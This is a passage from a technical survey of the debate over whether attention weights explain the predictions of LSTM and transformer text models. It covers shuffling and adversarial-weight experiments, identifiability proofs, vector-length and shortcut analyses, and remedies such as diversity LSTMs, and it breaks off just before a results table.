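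The design also makes the labels on the map accurate, because each vector in the average comes from a single variable, as in the text models without an encoder. But it limits what the map can explain, because the weights depend on which variables the hospital has measured and how long ago, not on the measured values. Two patients with the same measurement times would get the same map, even if one had normal results and the other was critically ill.

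The forecast also starts from the variable's own last value, which bypasses attention. In one case, the last lactate value was 16.96, and attention added 4.13 from recent values and 0.24 from slopes, for a forecast of 21.33. In the attention map for this case, bicarbonate has a larger weight than lactate (0.22 against 0.17), although most of the forecast came directly from the last lactate value.

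### When the accepted measures disagree

A defender of attention can reply that a low correlation shows only that two measures differ, not which one is wrong. Neely and colleagues made this objection in 2021 after comparing several explanation methods on a bidirectional LSTM and a small transformer. They concluded that researchers shouldn't judge a method by its agreement with others unless they know the right answer, as reported in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024). In 2022 Neely and colleagues found that the accepted methods did not correlate well with each other either, particularly in complex settings. They also showed that similar explanations can produce rankings with a low correlation, as with "of" and "time" in the example above.

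Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a larger comparison by Krishna and colleagues, which covered six methods and four tasks. The median Spearman correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For normally distributed scores, a Spearman correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.35, which is close to many of the figures for attention in Jain and Wallace's table. The models and tasks were different, so the results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that attention's disagreement with other measures is not unusual.

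Sarpong and Commey argue that every importance measure rests on assumptions about what it means for a word to matter. Leave-one-out, for example, requires deciding what counts as a word's absence. One can delete the word, replace it with a neutral word or average over many possible replacements, and each choice can give a different score. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements. In their view, asking which of two methods is correct usually means asking which requirements one prefers.

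This weakens the inference from low correlation to unfaithfulness, but an attention map can still mislead its readers. Even if leave-one-out isn't the true measure of importance, it does measure how much the output changes when a word is deleted. Many readers would expect deleting the darkest words on the map to change the output most. On the classification sets, the correlation between the LSTM's weights and these changes was only 0.05 to 0.44, so the full ranking of words by attention is a poor guide to the effect of deleting them.

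The gradients and leave-one-out scores in Jain and Wallace's experiments, however, measure the effect of one word at a time, so two words get low scores if either is enough for the rating. An attention map that highlights both would then disagree with leave-one-out even though it correctly shows which words the model relied on. Serrano and Smith's repeated removals avoid this problem, and attention still did worse than gradients in their tests.

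### Measuring importance directly

Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued that attention weights can be misleading explanations of predictions. To find out which words mattered, they recommended methods that measure the importance of the input directly. These methods cover the whole path from a word to the output, including the encoder before the attention layer and everything after it, while an attention weight describes only one step on that path.

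Thorne and colleagues (2019) provide some evidence for this advice without relying on correlations. They explained an LSTM's inference decisions with several methods, then made new predictions using only the words each method had selected. Lopardo and colleagues report that the words selected by LIME and a related method gave more accurate results than those selected by attention. LIME deletes many random combinations of words and fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from the words that remain.

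Lopardo and colleagues agree with Bastings and Filippova and compare the methods mathematically. Their model is a simplified transformer with one attention layer and a linear output. For a single set of attention weights, the output is

f = Σ_t α_t · u_t

where u_t is the output that word t would produce if it had all the weight. The gradient with respect to the word's vector e_t then works out as

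∂f/∂e_t = α_t · (A + (u_t − f) · B)

The vector A describes how a change in e_t affects the word's value, and B describes how it affects the word's attention score. Both are the same for every word. The attention weight is one factor in the gradient, so if all the u_t were equal, ranking the words by gradient length would give the same order as ranking them by attention. The rankings can differ because the gradient also depends on how far u_t is from the output f. A word with a modest weight can have a large gradient if its value is very different from those of the other words.

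In one example, a model judges the sentiment of a review containing the words "popular" and "questionable". All the methods rate "questionable" as highly important, but only the attention weights rank "popular" first, whether averaged over the model's several sets of weights or taken at their maximum. Only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the word's vector show that "questionable" lowered the score.

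Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the direct methods give more useful insights than attention weights. Their formulas explain why the methods differ, but how useful each method is depends on what a reader wants to know. The case for the direct methods is strong if the reader wants to know how a word affects the output. Attention weights that agree poorly with those methods may still describe something else well, such as where the decoder gets its information at one step. Low agreement also doesn't show that the prediction would stay the same with different weights. Researchers can find that out only by changing the weights.

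## Different attention weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace changed the weights in the second half of their 2019 paper. They took the same trained models, replaced the attention weights that a model had computed for a text, and checked whether the output changed. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If attention weights explain an output, very different weights should produce a different output.
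2. In practice, very different weights often produce almost the same output.
3. When they do, the alternative weights are as good an explanation as the original ones, even though the two maps highlight different words.
4. So the original map does not show why the model produced the output.

### One hundred shuffles

For each text, Jain and Wallace ran the encoder once and kept its hidden states. They randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times, each time passing the new weighted average of the hidden states to the output layer. They recorded the median change in the class probabilities.

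"Attention is not Explanation" plots the median change in the prediction against the largest attention weight in each text, because shuffling nearly equal weights can't change much. Many texts had a large top weight and still a small median change. An attention map of such a text suggests that the output depends on a few words, yet giving their weights to other words made little difference. The median shows the effect of a typical shuffle, so it would miss a word that reverses the prediction in the two or three shuffles where it receives the top weight.

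### A search for the most different weights

Jain and Wallace also used an optimisation program to search, for each text, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. For question answering they allowed 0.05, because small changes add up over many possible answers.

They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and α′, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

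JSD = ½ · Σ_t α_t · ln(α_t / m_t) + ½ · Σ_t α′_t · ln(α′_t / m_t)

Here m_t is the average of α_t and α′_t. The divergence is 0 when the weights are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when no word has weight in both sets. In a text of two words, changing the weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) gives a divergence of 0.37.

For many texts, the search found alternatives close to the maximum. Texts with one dominant weight were harder to manipulate, but the tendency was weak. In every data set, there were texts where the search could move a large weight elsewhere without affecting the output.

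In the film review with the phrase "what a waste of time", the search moved the large weight from "waste" to "was", and the score stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the review's attention weights changed the score by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the score, so highlighting either one is misleading.

A clear exception was when the model predicted from a hospital discharge summary that a patient had diabetes. In these cases, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only fairly similar alternatives. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these summaries are very reliable signs of diabetes. Summaries of patients without diabetes lack these words, and the search found very different weights for them.

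### Why alternatives are easy to find

The output layer of these models explains both the rule and the exception. It multiplies the context vector by a parameter vector θ and applies the logistic function σ, which turns the result into a probability. Since the context vector is a weighted average of the hidden states h_t, the output is

y = σ(Σ_t α_t · s_t), where s_t = θ · h_t

Each hidden state therefore has a single score s_t, and the output depends only on the weighted average of these scores. Suppose a review has three words with the scores −6, −4 and −5. The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give an average of −5, so the output is 0.007 in both cases, even though the two maps highlight different words.

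The search is even easier when the prediction is confident, because the logistic function is almost flat near 0 and 1. Any weights on these three words give an output between 0.002 and 0.018, but when the output is near 0.5, a tolerance of 0.01 allows the average score to move by only about 0.04.

Longer texts allow more ways to change the weights without changing the output. The average review in the IMDB collection has 179 words, each with its own weight. The weights must sum to 1 and the average score must stay the same, and these two constraints leave 177 independent ways to change the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, point to this freedom and say it is no surprise that Jain and Wallace found different weights that gave nearly the same prediction.

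However, the count shows only that alternative weights exist, and they may be similar to the original ones. Suppose one word in a discharge summary has a score of 8 and all the others have a score of −2. With a weight of 0.6 on the high-scoring word, the weighted average is 4 and the output is 0.98. Shuffling the weights will almost certainly move the 0.6 to another word, which drops the output to about 0.12. To keep the output within 0.01 of 0.98, the high-scoring word must keep a weight between about 0.55 and 0.68. Even if all the remaining weight moves to new words, the divergence can't go much above 0.3. The positive diabetes cases would behave this way if a few words had much higher scores than the rest.

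A recurrent encoder also tends to make the scores more alike because it mixes information between words. The state at "was", for example, may contain information about "waste". If so, the two maps of the film review highlight different words but point to the same evidence, stored in two places. Bibal and colleagues describe two later studies that fit this account. Tutek and Šnajder (2020) found that all the words in a text had roughly the same influence on an LSTM's prediction. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) repeated the shuffles and again saw little change in the outputs. They then trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states more distinct, which made the attention weights more faithful.

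### The same argument for transformers

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved a similar result for transformers. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which computes its own queries, keys, values and weights. For one token, a head's output is the product a · T, where a is a row of weights and T is a table with one value vector per token. If a change ã in the weights satisfies

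ã · T = 0

then a + ã gives exactly the same output as a. Such changes form what mathematicians call the null space of T.

Brunner and colleagues studied BERT, where each head's value vectors have 64 numbers. If a text has n tokens and n is more than 64, some value vectors must be linear combinations of others, so the null space has at least n − 64 dimensions. If the new weights also have to sum to 1, at least n − 65 dimensions remain, which is 114 for a text of 179 tokens and 447 for one of 512. These alternative weights meet a stricter standard than those of Jain and Wallace, because the head's entire output vector stays the same and the change doesn't affect any later layer.

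The new weights also can't be negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any direction keeps them positive. But a step that lowers a weight already close to zero must be small. The proof therefore guarantees that alternative weights exist, but not that a reader could see the difference on an attention map.

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect. They split each row of weights into a part in the null space and a part perpendicular to it, and call the second part "effective attention". In the three-word example, where the values are −6, −4 and −5, both (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have the effective attention (0.39, 0.26, 0.32). These numbers don't sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative, so effective attention can't be read as shares of a whole.

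On Wikipedia texts shorter than 64 tokens, BERT's effective attention was identical to its ordinary attention. The two correlated less as texts got longer. Other researchers had made the well-known finding that BERT's middle layers put large weights on a marker that separates sentences. These large weights disappeared in the effective attention, which means they had made no difference to the heads' output.

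Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, propose "efficient attention", a version of attention whose weights sum to 1. It gives each word one third for both sets of weights in the example. They report that weights that produce the same prediction have the same efficient attention, and that changing the efficient attention changes the prediction. They also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, but in the example the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become (0.82, −0.15, 0.33).

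Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues object in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) that Brunner and colleagues ignored how a head produces its weights. The scores are dot products of queries and keys, which usually have 64 numbers each, so a head can't produce every possible table of weights. It may therefore be unable to produce some of the alternatives in the proof. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than the proof suggests, though still not always unique. They also designed transformers with larger value vectors, which make the weights unique for texts up to a chosen length, and found no loss of performance on ten classification data sets.

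### Two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar objection about recurrent models. A model computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace cut this connection and chose new weights by hand, separately for each text. They did not show that any trained model would produce those weights, so in Wiegreffe and Pinter's view the alternatives are not equally good explanations of what the model did. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the alternative weights might be unlikely under the model's attention layer.

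The other objection is that an explanation need not be unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that attention scores provide "an explanation; not the explanation". The output layer may be able to produce the same prediction from many different averages, but the model still computed one particular set of weights.

### Models with uniform weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own on the classification tasks, with the same kind of LSTM. They first tested whether the models needed attention at all by retraining each one with equal weights on all hidden states and comparing the F1 scores. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

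| Data set | Learned attention | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Attention made little difference in the last three rows. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the two news tasks can't be used to settle the dispute, because weights that a model doesn't need won't explain its predictions. They dropped both tasks and kept SST as a borderline case. This is a reason to exclude the tasks from a test of attention in general, but it doesn't make their attention maps any better as explanations. Someone using the AG News model would still see highlighted words, with no sign that a model with uniform weights does equally well.

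### Models with different random seeds

A model's parameters start at random values, so two training runs on the same data give different models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary from the seed alone. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, but they varied a lot between runs for patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients less remarkable.

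Each model has its own hidden states and may get its information from different places, so the maps can differ without any of them being wrong. But if retraining a model gives the same prediction and highlights other words, a doctor can learn about that model from the highlighted words, but not about the signs of the disease.

### Attention weights as guides

The third test used the weights outside the model that had computed them. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple classifier that processes each word separately and takes a weighted average of the results. They set the weights for every text in advance and kept them fixed during both training and testing. If the LSTM's weights pick out informative words, they should help this classifier too.

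The table also includes weights from an adversary, an LSTM trained to make the same predictions as the original model while using different attention weights. The last row gives the adversary's own score.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
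| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| *The adversary's own predictions* | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |

The simple classifier did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned for itself. On three of the four tasks, it did much worse with the adversary's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception, anaemia, to its many positive cases and to the few telling words in them, which are hard to avoid. The adversary's weights were also closer to the original ones on this task.

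These results are good evidence that ordinary training leads an LSTM to give large weights to informative words. They don't show that the LSTM's prediction depended on those words, because the test measures how useful the weights are to a different classifier.

On IMDB, the adversary's F1 score was 0.905, as good as the original model's, but the simple classifier scored only 0.700 when given the adversary's weights. The adversary must have relied on hidden states at words that reveal little by themselves, presumably because the encoder had moved information there from the rest of the review. A map of the adversary's weights would highlight those words. Even though the adversary computed these weights with its learned parameters, the map would mislead anyone who took the highlighted words as the reason for the prediction.

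### A whole model trained to attend elsewhere

The adversary was Wiegreffe and Pinter's answer to their own objection about detached weights. Instead of choosing new weights for each text, they trained a complete second model with the loss

L = (difference in outputs) − λ · (difference in attention weights)

The sum covers all the training texts, so one set of parameters has to produce alternative weights for every text. A larger λ favours moving the weights further from the originals over keeping the predictions close. The table shows the adversaries with the best F1 scores among those whose average divergence from the original weights was above 0.4.

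| Data set | F1, original | F1, adversary | Average change in output | Average JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Models with clearly different attention weights can make nearly the same predictions, but how much the weights can differ depends on the task. On IMDB, an adversarial model with almost the maximum divergence (0.691) still scored 0.888. On diabetes, the score fell to 0.645 at the maximum divergence, and the positive cases were the hardest to manipulate, as in Jain and Wallace's experiments. On SST, Wiegreffe and Pinter could increase the divergence almost as much as they wanted.

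Jain and Wallace searched for separate attention weights for each text, and these could diverge much further from the original weights than the trained adversary's could for the same change in output. In a positive review that praises the "brilliant and moving performances" of two actors, their method put all the weight on a single word, whereas the trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the earlier experiments considerably exaggerated how far attention can be manipulated.

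Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirm that alternative weights exist for LSTMs on some tasks, and say this should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful account of how a model links inputs to outputs. They concede that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, analysing its attention does not reveal that link. In a talk about the paper, they set three conditions for treating attention as a faithful explanation: the model needs attention to perform well, trained models with similar predictions don't have very different weights, and the weights are useful outside their original context. They described the results as highly dependent on the task. The diabetes predictions come closest to meeting all three conditions, while the news tasks fail the first.

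### How often the output stays the same

The claim that very different weights often give the same output still holds after these replies for recurrent classifiers with two classes, though in a weaker form than Jain and Wallace first gave it. It is less secure for tasks such as question answering, where keeping the output the same means preserving a probability for every possible answer instead of a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that random shuffles considerably changed the answers to questions about CNN articles. In the published examples for question answering, the search had often moved the weight to another occurrence of the correct word, which hardly counts as a different explanation.

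According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found the same division. For tasks that classify a single text, they likened attention to a gate in an LSTM, whose values don't explain the model's reasoning. In translation and in tasks with a pair of texts, changing the learned weights made performance significantly worse.

### Whether different weights must change the output

Attention weights can explain a prediction even when changing them would not change it, if there is more than one sufficient reason for the prediction. Naim and Asher give the example of a film review with several favourable passages, any of which would be enough for a positive rating if the model gave it a high weight. The model may have relied on one passage, even though relying on another would have produced the same rating. Jain and Wallace reply that the model should then highlight all the passages.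 But the model is not trained to do this, because the training loss rewards correct ratings, not complete lists of evidence.

In such a case, the attention map correctly shows where most of the average came from, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that the rating would differ with the weight on another passage.

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, reject the whole approach on philosophical grounds. They use James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which a factor explains an outcome if a "surgical" change to that factor, one that leaves the other relevant variables fixed, would change the outcome. They argue that such a change is impossible for attention, because the weights depend on all the earlier layers and nobody can isolate their effect from the rest of the network. They conclude that attention weights alone can never give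 a causal explanation of a model's behaviour, so neither the original experiments nor new ones of the same kind could show otherwise.

This conclusion seems too strong. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states and the output layer fixed and changed only the weights, which affect the output only through the context vector. Their intervention is about as precise as an intervention can be, and it measures the direct effect of the weights on the output. The difficulty Grimsley and colleagues describe arises when someone uses the weights to draw conclusions about words, because changing a weight is not the same as changing the influence of a word. Researchers have also kept using interventions on networks, and Kadem and Zheng describe how intervening on attention heads became a key method for establishing causal relationships in transformers.

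Grimsley and colleagues recommend looking for non-causal explanations. One of their examples is the bridges of Königsberg. The layout of the bridges explains why no walk could cross each one exactly once, without any account of what a walker did. The counting argument is also non-causal. It explains why so many sets of weights lead to the same output, but not what in the text led to that output.

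### Whether the alternatives are equally good

The premise that alternative weights explain the output equally well is the weakest of the three when those weights are chosen by hand. The model computed only the original weights, so only they can describe what it did. Bibal and colleagues report that Ju and colleagues (2021) went further and argued that a model with manipulated weights isn't a trained model. But these objections support only the modest claim that an attention map records the weights the model used. The IMDB adversary shows that the words a map highlights need not be the reason for the prediction.

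Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tested the weights in another way. They measured how much information the hidden states with the largest weights carry about the model's output. Their measure, mutual information, is

I(H; Y) = Σ p(h, y) · ln[p(h, y) / (p(h) · p(y))]

It is 0 if the hidden state tells you nothing about the output, and grows as the output becomes easier to predict from the state. The test had four steps:

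1. For every text, rank the hidden states by attention weight.
2. Collect all the top-ranked states from the whole test set in one group, all the second-ranked states in another, and so on.
3. Sort similar states into clusters and compute the mutual information between the clusters and the outputs for each group.
4. Compare the order of the groups by information with their order by attention, using a version of Kendall's τ that counts mistakes near the top more heavily.

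For LSTMs with the additive score, the average correlation was 0.92. Across all encoders tested, it was 0.80 with the additive score and 0.45 with the dot product. When Wen and colleagues held the attention weights fixed and trained the rest of the model, the correlation fell on every data set. When they held the encoder fixed and retrained the attention, the correlation stayed about the same or rose slightly. Attention had therefore learned to find the informative states, and the encoder had not simply moved the information to the states that happened to have high weights. The ranking was unreliable when the weights were close together.

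They then repeated the test on adversaries trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. The correlation dropped by only 0.02 to 0.09 on the seven classification tasks. The method failed to produce different weights for question answering and inference, which is further evidence that alternatives are harder to find for those tasks.

Wen and colleagues take the small drops as a sign that attention is robust to manipulation, but the drops can also support the opposite view. On AG News, the adversary's weights had an average divergence of 0.664 from the originals, close to the maximum, yet the correlation fell by only 0.05. For a typical news story, the two models put their weight on almost entirely different hidden states. This is possible if many states carry the same information about the topic. It fits the idea that attention gives one explanation among several, but the test can't show which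 words decided the topic, because both sets of weights pass it.

The test also pools states from thousands of texts, so a high correlation describes how the model behaves in general, not why it made a particular prediction. A state can also contain information about the output that the output layer does not use. Wen and colleagues note that their test covers the hidden states, not the words.

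## Why a large weight can have little influence

Jain and Wallace found classifiers in which one word had most of the attention weight, yet moving that weight to another word hardly changed the output. Researchers have since found several causes of this and tried to build models without them. The causes differ between models and tasks, so a remedy that works for one model or task may not work for another.

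### Hidden states that mix words

In a recurrent encoder, the attention weight on position five applies to a hidden state that also holds information about other words and may hold little about the fifth word.

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar an LSTM's hidden states are to each other. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine similarity between each state h_t and the mean h̄ of all m states:

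conicity = (1/m) · Σ_t cos(h_t, h̄)

Conicity is 1 if all the states point in the same direction. The LSTM's conicity was between 0.43 and 0.77 on every data set, whereas vectors with random directions would have scored between 0.02 and 0.30.

The weights matter less when the hidden states are similar. Suppose a text has two hidden states, (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.3). The weights (0.9, 0.1) give the average (0.99, 0.03), and swapping them gives (0.91, 0.27), which is only slightly different. If the states were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap would change the average from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

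However, conicity compares whole vectors, and the output layer may use only part of them. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) are almost parallel, but if the output layer uses only the second component, the weights determine the result. This may be why predictions on the diabetes task depended heavily on the weights in Jain and Wallace's experiments, even though the task has a conicity of 0.61.

In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) passed each hidden state of a bidirectional LSTM through the output layer separately, as if it had all the attention weight. In one film review, almost every word's state gave nearly the same probability as the final prediction. On average, a single state gave the predicted class a probability of 0.71 for SST film reviews and 0.89 for news stories, where 0.5 would favour neither class. Tutek and Šnajder attribute this to the training, which rewards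 predicting the right class but doesn't require the encoder to retain which word was at each position.

The mixing of information from different words in the hidden states could also explain why some attention maps look odd. The LSTM that Mohankumar and colleagues tested put 28.6 per cent of its attention weight on punctuation in Yelp reviews, 34.0 per cent in Amazon reviews and 23.0 per cent in pairs of questions from the website Quora, although punctuation made up only 10 to 12 per cent of the tokens. They suggest that the hidden states may contain a summary of the context. If so, a large weight on a full stop could make sense, but a reader of the map would see only the full stop and not the context summarised in its hidden state.

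### Long and short vectors

An item's contribution to a weighted average is its weight times its vector. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. The attention map shades the first item nine times as strongly, although it contributes less than half as much.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these contributions in transformers. A transformer's attention head transforms each input vector x_j before averaging:

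f(x_j) = (x_j · W_V + b_V) · W_O

head output = Σ_j α_j · f(x_j)

They therefore measured the length of α_j · f(x_j) instead of the weight α_j alone. In BERT, the standard deviation of the length of f(x) was on average 22 per cent of the mean length. In one head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

BERT puts large weights on the marker between sentences, but the vectors they multiply are short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for this marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary words. Measured by the length of the weighted vector, the marker contributed little. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their weights showed no such pattern. Common words therefore seem to have less influence in BERT, in a way that an attention map can't show.

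Taking length into account also improved word alignments. Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English and aligned each English word with the source word that had the largest weight when the decoder received the English word as input. The error rate in the best layer was 0.298. It fell to 0.250 when they instead chose the source word with the longest weighted vector, which was better than fast-align (0.284) but worse than GIZA++ (0.210). When they used the step where the decoder predicts the English word, the error rate fell from 0.477 to 0.414, so length explains only part of the mismatch.

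A vector's length doesn't fully measure its influence. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and a long vector may have little effect on later layers. Kobayashi and colleagues did not test recurrent networks, but an LSTM's hidden states can also differ in length, because the output gate scales every component. A large weight on a short hidden state could therefore have little influence too.

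### Weights that carry the answer

The layers after attention can also get information from the pattern of weights itself, which Bai, Liang and colleagues call a combinatorial shortcut in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020). In their extreme example, the attention layer puts the weight on the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one, whatever those words are. Later layers can then classify the text from the position of the weight.

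To show that such shortcuts occur, they trained classifiers on IMDB film reviews and limited the attention layer to the first five tokens of each review and the letters A, B, C and D, which they added to every review. The letters contain no information about the rating because they are always the same, but the query summarized the whole review. The table shows the percentage of attention weight on each letter when the model simply added up the weighted vectors.

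| Reviews | A | B | C | D | All four letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 68.3 |
| Negative | 0.1 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 18.5 | 93.5 |

The attention layer had learned a code in which A meant positive and the other three letters meant negative. The word vector for A is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the vectors for the other three are closer to "bad". This may be why the code was similar across ten training runs. When a more complex network processed the weighted vectors, the letters received 17.0 per cent of the weight in positive reviews and 85.2 per cent in negative ones. They would have received 44 per cent if the weight had been split evenly over nine tokens.

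In this case the weights strongly influence the output, but the highlighted tokens don't describe the film. The experiment shows that shortcuts are possible, but it doesn't measure how common they are. When a model can attend to only five words of a review, training strongly favors using a code, because those words rarely reveal the rating.

Bai and colleagues compare the problem to a biased study. Uranium miners might live as long as other people because mainly strong people become miners, so comparing the two groups would hide the harm that mining does. Similarly, the layers after attention receive only the combinations of texts and weights that the attention layer produces, not random ones, and they can learn from the weights as well as from the words.

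### Tasks with one text and tasks with two

Some tasks barely need attention. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) compared classification of a single text with tasks that involve a second text, such as inference, question answering and translation. The table shows how much performance dropped when they gave every item the same weight, either throughout training and testing or only after normal training. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which is measured in BLEU scores.

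| Data set | Learned weights | Uniform throughout | Uniform after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| World or business news | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 |

Models trained with uniform weights lost at most one point on each of the four single-text data sets, a result similar to that of Wiegreffe and Pinter's test. Changing the weights after training lowered scores by up to 10.7 points. A trained classifier can therefore depend on its attention weights even if the task doesn't require attention.

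Vashishth and colleagues compare attention in a single-text classifier to a gate because the score for each word depends only on that word's hidden state and on fixed parameters, so the layer just scales each state up or down. In tasks with two texts, the score also depends on the other text or, in translation, on the decoder's state. The weights in a gate can still show which states the model has let through, so the comparison doesn't rule out attention as an explanation, but it helps explain why single-text classifiers can work without attention.

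The large drop in accuracy on inference is also weaker evidence than it looks. In these models, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence affects the answer only through the weights. Uniform weights therefore remove all information about the second sentence, and accuracy falls to about 34 per cent, the level of guessing among three classes. The experiment shows that the weights carried information about the second sentence, but not that the highlighted words explain the answer. The design relies on something similar to a combinatorial shortcut, because the classifier must predict the relation between the two sentences without receiving the second one directly.

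Translation is a better test, since with uniform weights the decoder still receives the average of all the source states. Training this way lowered the BLEU score on Multi30k by about a third, so the model benefited from being able to select states.

### Translation one word at a time

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested the attention weights in an LSTM model that translated German into English. For each word of the translation, they kept the earlier words fixed, changed the weights only for that step, and checked whether the model still chose the same word. They separated function words, such as "the" and "is", from content words, such as "planet".

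| Change to the weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them | 33% | 6% |
| Make them all equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the largest | 52% | 15% |
| Any of these three | 68% | 21% |
| Set all to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Keep only the largest | 71% | 83% |

In one sentence, the model put most of its weight on "verfügbar" and wrote "accessible", the correct translation. It still wrote "accessible" when "verfügbar" had no weight and "alle" ("all") had the most. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention can't reliably explain the model's decisions. They add that their percentages are minimums, since they tried only three kinds of alternative weights.

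The conclusion holds for function words, which the model can often predict from the words it has already written. The clearest case was the end-of-sentence marker, which survived at least one of the three changes in 94 per cent of its occurrences. Some content words were also easy to predict. "Course" survived in 87 per cent of cases, perhaps because it often follows "of".

For most content words, however, the results support using attention weights as an explanation. Removing the largest weight changed 85 per cent of these words, while keeping only that weight left 83 per cent unchanged. The hidden state with the largest weight was therefore usually both necessary and sufficient for the model's choice of word, though that state may also have contained information about neighbouring words.

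The best-known pictures of attention came from translation and image captioning, where the model has to find different information for each word it writes. Critics mainly tested classification, which often doesn't require this. In their 2022 survey of the debate, Bibal and colleagues list only two studies that tested translation and none that tested captioning. The evidence against attention maps is therefore strongest for text classifiers, and it would be a mistake to apply it unchanged to the translation alignment grids of 2014.

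### Keeping hidden states distinct

If the problem is that hidden states are too similar, one remedy is to force them apart. Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. Their orthogonal LSTM computes a state ĥ_t as usual, then removes the part of it that points in the same direction as the sum S of the earlier states:

h_t = ĥ_t − (ĥ_t · S / S · S) · S

The diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary design but adds the conicity, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. This lowered conicity to between 0.04 and 0.24. Accuracy fell by about 5 points on questions about CNN articles and by at most about 2.5 points on the other data sets.

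The weights of the diversity LSTM agreed better with gradients than those of an ordinary LSTM on every data set except SNLI. The Pearson correlation, which compares the scores and not just their order, rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp reviews and from 0.19 to 0.58 on Quora questions, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI. Shuffling the weights changed the output much more than in the ordinary LSTM, and on several data sets, removing states in order of weight changed the decision sooner.

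The maps also became more plausible. Punctuation now received 3.1 per cent of the weight on Yelp, 13.8 per cent on Amazon and 3.4 per cent on Quora questions. Annotators who compared maps from the two models preferred those from the diversity LSTM in 72 per cent of cases on Yelp, 62 per cent on SNLI, 88 per cent on Quora and 99 per cent on the simplest bAbI task. The SNLI result illustrates the difference between plausible and faithful explanations, because people preferred the new maps even though those maps agreed less with gradients.

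### Tying each state to its word

Tutek and Šnajder tried to make each hidden state retain more information about its own word. They compared three changes to an LSTM classifier:

- appending the word's vector e_t to its hidden state h_t;
- tying the two together by adding (δ/T) · Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖² to the loss, where T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty;
- training the encoder to fill in masked words as well as to classify texts.

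The table shows how many F1 points each model lost when its attention weights were shuffled. All the models used the additive score.

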